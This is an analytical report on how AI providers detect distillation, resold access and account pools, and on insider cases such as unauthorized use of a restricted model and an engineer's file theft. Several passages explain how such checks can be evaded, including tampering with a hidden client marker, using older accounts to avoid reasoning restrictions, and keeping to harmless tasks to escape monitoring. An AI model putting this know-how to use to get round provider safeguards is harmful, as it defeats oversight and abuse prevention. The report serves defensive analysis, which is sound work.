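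An indicator can go out of date quickly. A home IP address that a residential proxy used on Monday may carry only the household's own traffic by Friday, and a company that blocks it then because another company flagged it will lock out the household. One company's error can also get a customer blocked by every other provider.

When companies share indicators, it is harder to tell whether their findings are independent. In February, Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This strongly supports Anthropic's findings if the partners had identified those actors before Anthropic contacted them. If they looked only after receiving Anthropic's list, a match would confirm that the same card or address appeared at both companies, but not that Anthropic had correctly identified its owner.

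### What the cut of 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, reports "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is now 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

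The claim therefore concerns Claude's hidden reasoning. It does not mean Anthropic has removed 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts, or that distillers receive 90 percent fewer answers. A laboratory that collects only Claude's final answers and finished code could be getting as much as before.

The Tribune lists three kinds of defence. Anthropic restricts where a piece of reasoning can be used, screens prompts with a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans, limits or charges accounts that keep trying. Only the last depends on finding the accounts. The American agencies recommend making answers worse for training, but none of these defences does that to Claude's answers. The defences mainly keep the most valuable part of the output from whoever is asking, so they can work even when Anthropic doesn't know that two accounts have the same operator.

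Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the restriction. Claude's reasoning reaches the customer's program in encrypted blocks, which the program sends back with the rest of the conversation. By changing the earlier part of the conversation, a user could sometimes get Claude to print a block's contents. Anthropic now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed.

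For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule covers only accounts opened since August 31, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse on new accounts. Operators can therefore avoid the rule on those models by using older accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. For all six models, it also applies to access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

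On four of the models, only the account that created a block of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can have Claude read that block. This affects even relays that have nothing to do with distillation. When a relay moves a programmer's conversation to another account, the encrypted reasoning moves too, but Anthropic discards it. Claude then answers without it, which can take longer and use more tokens. Any extra tokens add to the cost of switching accounts, since the relay already loses the discount for repeated text when it switches.

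The same check could help to detect a pool. To discard a block, Anthropic has to recognise that it came from an unlinked account, so it could record each time a conversation moves between such accounts. If twenty accounts kept sending back one another's reasoning, they would very probably belong to the same pool. One or two cases would mean little, because the same thing happens when a programmer switches from a personal to a work account mid-session. Anthropic presents the check as a protection for privacy and against distillation, and does not describe using it to detect pools.

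Anthropic has also become quicker at finding accounts. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after a campaign began. At the Alibaba campaign's average rate, an account would have about two exchanges in two hours. The two-hour figure describes only the fastest bans, and an average or median would give a better estimate of how much a typical campaign collects before its accounts are banned.

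Anthropic's countermeasures also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, a company that sends 100,000 requests a day could lose up to 100 of them. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a company could pay for requests that were wrongly blocked. The errors would probably mostly affect customers with particular needs, such as a tutoring service that asks Claude to show every step of its work. Developers have also had to change software that shortens or edits long conversations.

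Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited it. Any such count also leaves out extraction that the company doesn't recognise. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning a week and Anthropic recognised 80. If the recognised part falls to 8 and the other 20 units continue unnoticed, Anthropic measures a cut of 90 percent, but the true total is 28 and the real cut is 72 percent. If distillers have moved to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, the real cut is smaller still.

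The figure also covers only Anthropic's platform, as KultureGeek notes, so some distillers may have turned to other companies' models. Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long its defences will work against new techniques.

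## Client markers and identity checks in use

A relay hides its customers' computers from the provider, but Claude Code runs on those computers and can read their settings. In spring 2026 Anthropic added a hidden check to the program, and users discovered it about three months later. Identity checks and ownership rules, by contrast, are meant to establish who a customer is before the requests arrive.

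### A mark in the date line

Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a user can give it another address, such as a company gateway or a relay. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Anthropic had the program run checks in that case from version 2.1.91, released on April 2. The program compared the computer's time zone with Asia/Shanghai and Asia/Urumqi, and searched the address for Chinese domains and the names of AI laboratories.

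The program encoded the result in the line of its standing instructions to the model that gives today's date. It changed the date format and replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with a nearly identical character. Two date formats and two apostrophes would be enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The user would not notice the change, and a relay that forwarded the prompt unaltered would deliver the mark to Anthropic.

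The time zone is a fairly precise clue because computers in Singapore, Taipei and Hong Kong normally use different zone names from Shanghai's, even though they keep the same time. If an account registered in Germany sends requests from a server in Frankfurt, a date line indicating a computer set to Shanghai time gives the provider information that the connection could not. A traveller who uses an employer's gateway could produce the same mismatch.

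Schmalbach notes in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the custom address might belong to a corporate gateway or a program on the user's own machine. The check therefore ran for many ordinary companies, even if most matched nothing. According to AgentPedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained*, it never ran for people who connected directly to Anthropic, and its built-in list held roughly 147 domains and 11 laboratory keywords. Team Cymru found 10,867 relays in its first count alone. One domain can cover several servers, but a fixed list that short probably missed most of the market, and the check would have had to rely on the time zone to detect the rest.

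The mark also depended on the customer using Claude Code. A lab that collected answers with its own script would not have sent Claude Code's date line, so the check was better suited to finding programmers who buy cheap access than automated distillation.

### What discovery did to the signal

Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the check at the end of June. Anthropic had disguised the relevant code with a simple encoding so that a plain text search wouldn't find it. But Claude Code has to decode the list to use it, and anyone with a copy of the program can study how it does so.

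A signal made on the user's machine is also open to tampering, because the program reads settings that the user controls and its report passes through the relay before it reaches the provider. Nobody has a reason to interfere with the signal while it is secret. Once it is known, only the people it was meant to catch have a reason to interfere, and that reason is strong.

In an invented sample of 1,000 requests from relays and 9,000 from legitimate gateways, 60 percent of the relay requests and 0.5 percent of the others carry the mark. The provider flags 600 relay requests and 45 legitimate ones, so 93 percent of its flags are correct. If only 3 percent of relay requests still carry the mark after publication, the provider flags 30 relay requests and the same 45 legitimate ones, and only 40 percent of its flags are correct. The other 970 relay requests carry no mark, so a missing mark does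 not show that a request is legitimate.

The records from before the discovery are still useful because operators cannot change requests they have already sent. Anthropic could use three months of marked traffic to identify relay accounts and then study what else those accounts have in common. Whether it did so is unknown. In the remarks that The Decoder quotes, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, gave no figures on what the mark had detected.

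### Consent and disclosure

LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so users rely on Anthropic not to collect data without their knowledge. The release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check. LegitMichel777 also argued that skilled attackers could easily get past the check, in which case honest users would lose some privacy for little gain in security.

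Shihipar replied that the check was an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would remove it in the next day's release. The Reddit post is dated April 2, slightly later than the launch he described.

That explains the purpose but does not answer the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since a full description in the release notes would have shown relay operators what to remove. But it could have told users, without describing the method, that Claude Code may report their time zone and gateway address. That would have alerted operators to look for the signal, which might then have stopped working sooner.

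Anthropic already documents another marker in Claude Code, an attribution block that contains the program's version and fingerprint. Anthropic's guide for gateway operators explains where the block goes and how to turn it off, so a company can inspect it and decide whether to send it. Anthropic's endpoint normally removes the block before the model processes the prompt. The block has a narrower purpose than the other marker because it identifies the software, not the user's country.

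The marker became public only weeks after another dispute about hidden measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. Such covert measures, including the altered answers that the American agencies recommend as a defense against distillation, work only while the target is unaware of them.

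### What an identity document proves

OpenAI announced a check called Verified Organization in April 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reports that developers must submit a government ID from a supported country to use the most advanced models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations are not eligible. OpenAI said a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

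The identity check links an organisation to a document, but it does not show who will hold the organisation's API keys a week later. A verified organisation can put its key into a relay as easily as an unverified one can.

The 90-day rule is more useful than it looks, provided OpenAI also closes bad accounts quickly. If an operator wants to keep *N* verified organisations open and each lasts *L* days before OpenAI closes it, the operator needs about

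90*N* / *L*

different IDs. To keep 50 organisations open, it would need 25 IDs if each organisation lasted 180 days, 150 if each lasted 30 days, and 1,500 if each lasted three. At the dollar or two that Cheng's Indonesian recruits earned, even 1,500 IDs would be cheap, but the operator would have to find that many willing people.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. *Identity verification on Claude* says users must show physical photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs or student cards. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may request verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks.

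A live selfie adds evidence that the person in the identity document was present, which a stolen scan cannot provide. This evidence covers only the few minutes of the check. Afterwards the account uses an ordinary login, so other people can use it if the owner shares access, as they can with an account opened with a passkey.

An identity check midway through an account's life may be harder for the operator of an account pool to pass than one at sign-up. The operator would have to find the person recruited at sign-up, perhaps months later and in another country. But someone who has lent an account to a friend can take the selfie and let the friend continue using the account. The provider learns only that the enrolled person is still available, not who typed the last prompt.

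### The privacy cost

Identity checks collect sensitive data from everyone who takes them, even when they reveal little about later requests. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* explains that Persona Identities, which runs the checks for Anthropic, creates a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. If that template leaks, the user can't change their face as they would a password. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about how the companies would store and reuse their data.

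Anthropic says that it decides how long to keep the data, that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic does not train models on them. Its staff can open the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but do not copy the images. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The current version refers to "fraud prevention partners" in general and limits them to providing and supporting verification and fraud prevention.

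Anthropic's age check collects much less. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company Yoti deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. That is enough for an age check but would be less useful against account pools, because a provider that keeps nothing cannot tell whether one person has verified twenty accounts, or recheck a document when a banned user appeals. A provider could keep a coded record of the document number without the picture. This would catch repeated use of a document and intrude less on privacy than keeping the picture.

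### Owners, employers and regions

Anthropic's regional rules depend on facts that an ID document often does not contain. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) states that the ban on companies majority-owned by companies in unsupported regions covers indirect ownership and any other ownership structure that gives control. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad, and argued that China's laws could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate.

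Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, called the restrictions the first formal, public ban of their kind by a major American AI company. He expected them to have a modest commercial effect. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

Ownership can be hard to establish even with accurate paperwork. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Dublin. The Beijing company's indirect share of the Dublin firm is 36 percent, but it controls the firm through the holding company. The rule also covers control, so the firm probably falls under the ban. The Irish registration number would confirm that the firm exists, but to apply the rule, Anthropic would also need to know who owns the holding company and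 whether the shares changed hands after enrolment.

Anthropic's revised regional policy takes effect on November 12, 2026. Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that it excludes organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, or majority-controlled by people or companies from one. Their staff may not use Claude even from a country where it is available. The policy also covers Claude on cloud platforms and through authorised intermediaries, where Anthropic may see little of the traffic. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the regional policy binding on business customers and their users.

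Anthropic presents the new text as a clarification. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* cites Anthropic's October 8 explanation and adds that a Russian passport alone is not a reason to exclude someone. A Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude.

A passport check is of very limited use when permission to use Claude for work depends on a person's employer, which neither a passport nor a network address shows. For example, two Russian citizens who share a flat in Berlin have the same kind of passport and the same network address. If one works remotely for a Moscow company and the other for a German one, only the second may use Claude for work.

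Nationality mattered more under the US order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Claude models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. A passport check could establish the nationality of the person who enrolled, but not of anyone who used the account later.

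Regional rules can also block people they were probably not meant to exclude. izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* reports that Anthropic's list excludes five Ukrainian regions, including all of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, without distinguishing Russian-occupied areas from cities under Ukrainian control. Residents of the city of Zaporizhzhia lost access on both mobile and home connections. The location check worked correctly, so a more accurate detector would not have helped them.

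### Sharing rules and usage limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid subscribers to share their logins. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* also make the account holder responsible for activity on the account, so if someone uses it to write malware, Anthropic can close the account without knowing who typed the prompt. The rule helps less when the only violation is that a second person used the account.

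A provider can impose usage limits without detecting who is sharing or reselling access. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying subscribers, saying that some people were running Claude Code around the clock and that others were sharing accounts or reselling access. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

Suppose a weekly limit allows as much work as a busy programmer does in 40 hours. A reseller who had been using the account for all 168 hours of the week could now sell only about a quarter as much. A couple who each used their account for 15 hours would not reach the limit. The provider would have cut the reseller's income without having to determine which account was being resold.

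A programmer who runs agents overnight reaches the usage limit as quickly as a reseller does, and both then have a reason to open more accounts. The provider then has to link more accounts, each less active, which is harder than noticing a single account in constant use.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published its total bans for four half-years in the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The last two columns are calculated from those rounded figures.

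| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

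Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not say how many bans were for sharing, resale or location. A few operations that register accounts in bulk could be responsible for much of the increase.

Few appeals would succeed if nearly all of a provider's bans were correct. ASI 启示录, in *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, instead takes the success rate of about one in ten as a sign that appeals are nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban innocent users than miss guilty ones. The campaign site No AI Lockout cites the earlier rate of 3.3 percent as evidence of the scale of lockouts. The rise to 10.6 percent could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at correcting them.

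The number of wrongful bans depends on two shares that nobody outside Anthropic knows. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic never reinstates a guilty account,

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *r*)

If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.37 percent of all bans. If one in ten appealed and half of those won, there were 840,000, or about 7 percent. The false positive rate is instead the share of legitimate accounts that Anthropic bans. Calculating it would also require the number of legitimate accounts, which can be far larger than the number of bans.

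Polls of banned users have a similar problem. They leave out every legitimate user who kept an account, and people who feel wronged are more likely to answer. No AI Lockout invites such people to send in their stories, so it will hear from few who think they deserved a ban. Some respondents may also be sincere but mistaken, such as a customer who bought a cheap login without knowing it came from a pool.

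Individual complaints can still show how the process works. ASI 启示录 describes a developer who lost a paid Max subscription without warning on October 3. The rejection of the developer's appeal cited a breach of the usage policy but no particular clause. Another user lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending a message. If this report is true, the ban must have been based on sign-up evidence such as the network address, email or card, because there was no behaviour to judge.

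Anthropic could estimate the share of wrongful bans much more accurately by investigating a random sample of its bans by hand, as Facebook did with the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged. If it found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the share would probably be between 2 and 4 percent. Publishing separate results for resale and regional bans would show whether the checks behind them are less reliable than the others.

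### Revenue from customers in breach

Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its rules. That is $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion of the $33.242 billion total. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* says the breaches include unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries.

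The prospectus says that finding and investigating a breach takes time, and that payments count as revenue until Anthropic restricts the customer's access. The figure therefore leaves out customers Anthropic has not caught and includes any it wrongly accused. Delay is also profitable in the short term, at least when the customer pays with a genuine card. But Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, according to Sostav, and many owners of Russian accounts lost access in October. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that, before it goes public, the company wants to remove customers who break the regional policy.

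### Choosing customers in advance

A developer can offer a model with strong hacking abilities only to customers it has chosen, instead of searching for bad ones among millions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

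A small group of users makes false positives easier to handle. If each of the 150 organisations gave access to 100 people, a check that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of users would produce about 15 mistakes, and Anthropic could ask each organisation's security team about them. The same error rate among 10 million ordinary accounts would produce about 10,000 mistakes. But the vetting covers only the organisation, which then decides which employees and contractors to trust with the model.

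## Cases involving employees and contractors

A company that gives people access to a restricted model or to confidential files relies on them not to share that access. In the three cases below, a contractor, an engineer and remote workers hired under false names all had genuine access. The cases were discovered through a journalist's source, a presentation to investors and a delay in typing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

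Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organisations (The Standard, *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

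The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model when Bloomberg asked. The claims about how the group got in and what else it could reach rely much more on the unnamed person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the longest passage on the method. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* covers the other models, and VKTR lists what Anthropic had not confirmed.

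| Question | Anthropic's position in April | The unnamed person's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | It was investigating a report that they had, through a vendor's environment | Yes, from the day of the announcement |
| How did they get in? | Not confirmed | Through a forum member's access as a contractor, combined with online research |
| How far did they get? | No evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment | They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models |
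| What did they do? | Not confirmed | Harmless tasks, such as building simple websites |
| Had the access ended? | Not confirmed | No |

The online research reportedly helped the group guess the model's network address. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) also mentions shared vendor accounts and API keys, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

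Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, although it may already have noticed something. A system that looked for hacking requests would probably have missed this group, because its members kept to harmless tasks to avoid attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

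A check on who may use each model could have worked sooner. If the contractor had approval only for older models, the server should have refused his first request to Mythos and recorded the attempt, even though he had the right address. If he had approval for Mythos, the check would have let him in, and Anthropic would have needed evidence that other people were using his account.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Suppose each company gave access to 50 people, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 would do so is

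1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 86%

With five people at each company, the chance falls to 18 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer should ask each company how many people need the model. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, but offered no evidence.

### The engineer at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. He had permission to read confidential documents about the centres, so no login check could have stopped him. The dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out prosecutors' allegations.

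| Date | What happened | What Google knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 | Ding uploaded over 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account | It did not notice the uploads |
| November 24, 2023 | He presented his own AI start-up to investors in Beijing | Nothing |
| December 2 | He uploaded more files from China to a second personal account | It detected these uploads by December 8 |
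| December 4, 6 and 8 | A colleague scanned his badge at his US office while he was in China | The badge records placed him in the office |
| December 8 | He told an investigator he wanted proof of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files | It did not know about the earlier uploads |
| December 26 | He resigned | It did not know that he had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing |
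| December 29 | Google learned of the presentation, suspended his access and searched his past activity | It found the earlier uploads and saw the badge scans on camera footage |

Google therefore found the first uploads 587 days after they began. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as Ding's former intern. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so he would seem to be at work.

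The stolen files described Google's AI chips, the machines and network cards that connect them, and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips at once. They did not include model weights, so a competitor could use them to design a data centre but not to run Google's Gemini model.

Google had software that logged transfers out of its network. Ding copied the contents of documents into new files before uploading them, and prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection. His pace may also have helped, since 1,000 files spread evenly over the 346 days is about three a day, which would not stand out in an engineer's daily activity. A running total for each personal account would have been more useful than a daily limit, provided the software could recognise confidential text copied into a new file.

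The best opportunity came on December 8, when Google had already caught Ding uploading files. If investigators had searched all his past transfers that day, they could have found the other 1,000 files three weeks sooner. The delay may have mattered because the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

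Google also had an "Impossible Location Signal", which alerted its security team if an employee's badge and network address were in different places. Scanning Ding's borrowed badge in California could mislead someone checking office attendance, but it would trigger the signal if he logged in from China with a Chinese address. It would not trigger the signal if he stayed off the network that day or if his connection seemed to come from California. It is unclear from the indictment whether the signal produced an alert.

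Access to the files may have been too broad for unusual reading to stand out. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) adds that, according to the defence, Google labelled files inconsistently and some had no confidentiality notice. Prosecutors, however, alleged that Google limited access to the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work. Labels matter to detection as well as to the legal argument, because software that relies on them will ignore unlabelled confidential files.

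In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors had proved that he took the files but not that he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government.

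A judge sentenced former Google engineer Ding in September to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him in October. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

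### Company laptops in other people's homes

North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, earning money for their government and sometimes collecting information. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running in laptop farms.

In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced a 102-month prison sentence for Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. The department said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Agents found over 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023, three years after the scheme began. In June 2025, the department had announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

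Each employer could check its own laptop and find nothing wrong. The employer had bought and set up the machine, its disk encryption was on, its updates were current, its security software was running, and it connected from a home in the right state. All of those readings could be accurate without showing who was using the laptop, because attestation identifies only the device. An employer that sent one laptop to Chapman's address also had no reason to know about the other 90.

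Employers might have discovered the laptop farm sooner if they had compared delivery addresses. Two workers at one address are weak evidence, because couples and flatmates often work from home, but dozens of laptops from unrelated companies are hard to explain. Employers would need a way to compare addresses without showing one another where their staff live.

### What remote control leaves on a laptop

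The person abroad can control the laptop through an installed program or plugged-in hardware. A remote-control program runs on the laptop and opens network connections there, so the employer's security software can usually detect it. Many companies' technical support staff use the same kind of program, so the employer has to know which programs it approved and when support sessions took place.

Remote-control hardware receives the picture that the laptop sends to a monitor, passes it over the internet, and returns the other person's typing through what the laptop treats as an ordinary keyboard. Because the hardware works from outside the laptop, there is no extra program on the laptop to find. The hardware can also use its own network connection.

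| Evidence on the laptop | Remote-control program | Remote-control hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A running program | Usually visible | None needed |
| A network connection to the controller | Usually visible | Not visible if the hardware has its own connection |
| A keyboard or monitor being connected | Not necessarily | Usually recorded, but it may look ordinary |
| Camera and microphone | Available unless the helper covers or disables them | Available, but they record the helper's room |
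| Location of the person typing | Sometimes suggested by the connection | Not recorded |

Security software can record the make and model that a keyboard or monitor reports. A match with known remote-control hardware is a strong clue, but a device can report a false make and model. A new monitor alone means almost nothing if the laptop is used at a desk. The employer has more reason to ask questions if the monitor never disconnects and the laptop never moves, although an employee with a permanent home office could produce the same record.

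### A delay of 110 milliseconds

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Amazon caught North Korean IT worker tracing keystroke data* reported that Amazon had discovered a North Korean IT worker. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* relays the account of Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer. A staffing agency had supplied an administrator who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon had sent the person a laptop. Security software raised an alarm because keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen.

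Hackread's *Keyboard Lag Leads Amazon to North Korean Impostor in Remote Role* adds that the laptop was in an Arizona home while someone abroad controlled it. This makes the published explanation puzzling. If Amazon measured only the time a keystroke took to travel from the laptop to its servers, the measurement would begin after the keystroke had reached Arizona, so the operator's distance from Arizona would not add to the measured delay.

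The gaps between keystrokes would not reveal a steady delay either. Suppose a worker presses two keys at times *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, and they take *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> to arrive. The gap that the laptop records is

(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + (*D*<sub>2</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub>)

If two keystrokes each take 110 milliseconds to reach the laptop, the gap between them stays the same. If the first takes 110 and the second takes 130, a gap of 150 milliseconds becomes 170. Software on the laptop could therefore use the typing to detect changes in the delay, but not its length. To measure the length, it would have to time something that travelled to the distant person's machine and back, such as messages from a remote-control program. The public accounts do not explain what Amazon measured.

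The 110-millisecond figure is also a poor guide to where the person was. Arizona is about 10,000 kilometres from North Korea, so light in a perfectly straight optical fibre would take 100 milliseconds to make the round trip. Real cables are longer and add other delays, so a 110-millisecond round trip would suggest somewhere nearer than North Korea. If the figure covered only one direction, North Korea would be well within range.

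Amazon treated the delay as a reason to investigate, so it watched the worker's activity for a few days and obtained the job application. Amazon published no false positive rate, and one success does not show how many employees with slow home connections set off the same alarm. The case still supports recording this kind of delay on managed laptops, because a long delay can prompt a closer look when every device check passes.

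### Comparing badges, logins and travel

An employer can detect some shared access by comparing records that should agree. The table takes an employee based in California.

| Badge | Network login | Travel record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | China | None | Someone else has the badge or login, or a VPN has changed the apparent location |
| California | California | China | Someone is using the employee's badge and laptop, or the employee cancelled the trip |
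| None | China | China | The employee is working abroad, with or without permission |
| None | California | None | The employee is working from home, or someone abroad is operating the laptop |

This comparison suits Ding's case better than Amazon's. A worker who never visits an office has no badge record to contradict, and a laptop farm supplies a home address in the expected place. The method also depends on complete travel records. Google told employees to report remote work abroad, but someone hiding a trip will not report it. A conflict between records is most useful when it leads an investigator to evidence harder to fake, such as the camera footage that showed who was holding Ding's badge.

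### Separate accounts, expiry and approval

If a vendor gives one login to its whole team, the model's developer cannot tell who made a request. Suppose 30 testers share a login and five outsiders join them. Total use rises by about a sixth, which a busy week could also explain. If each tester instead has a separate account and one shares theirs with the five outsiders, use of that account rises to about six times its usual level while the others stay the same. The developer can also close that account without interrupting the other 29 testers.

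Expiring access limits how long a mistake can last. If the contractor's access to Mythos had ended after seven days, the forum's reported use would have stopped a week before Bloomberg's article, unless he had renewed his access. Renewal therefore needs a current reason, such as an unfinished test, and someone at the developer to confirm it. If the system automatically renews access for anyone still employed, expiry ends access only for people who have left.

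Expiry would have helped less with Ding, whose work gave him a continuing reason to read the documents. Google could still have removed his access to designs he no longer needed. This slows honest engineers somewhat, because old documents often help them diagnose new faults.

Requiring a second person's approval adds a check before someone takes an unusual step, such as giving a contractor a new model or moving a large set of confidential files. Developers apply a stricter version of this check to model weights. The second person has to understand the request and be free to refuse it. Ding persuaded a colleague to scan his badge for him, so it would be unwise to let employees choose their own approver, especially someone they had supervised.

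Approval also creates a record that investigators can compare with what the employee later did, such as moving 1,000 files when a manager had approved the transfer of 20. But staff who must approve 50 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the rule should cover only a few actions.

### Checks at hiring

Employers have their best chance to stop a laptop farm before they send the laptop. They can check an identity document against the applicant's face on a live call, contact previous employers through numbers they looked up themselves, and confirm that the delivery address belongs to the applicant. Handing over the laptop in person is slower, but it means someone has to collect it at a known place. The applicant might send a helper, so whoever hands over the laptop needs a picture from the interview to compare with the person collecting it.

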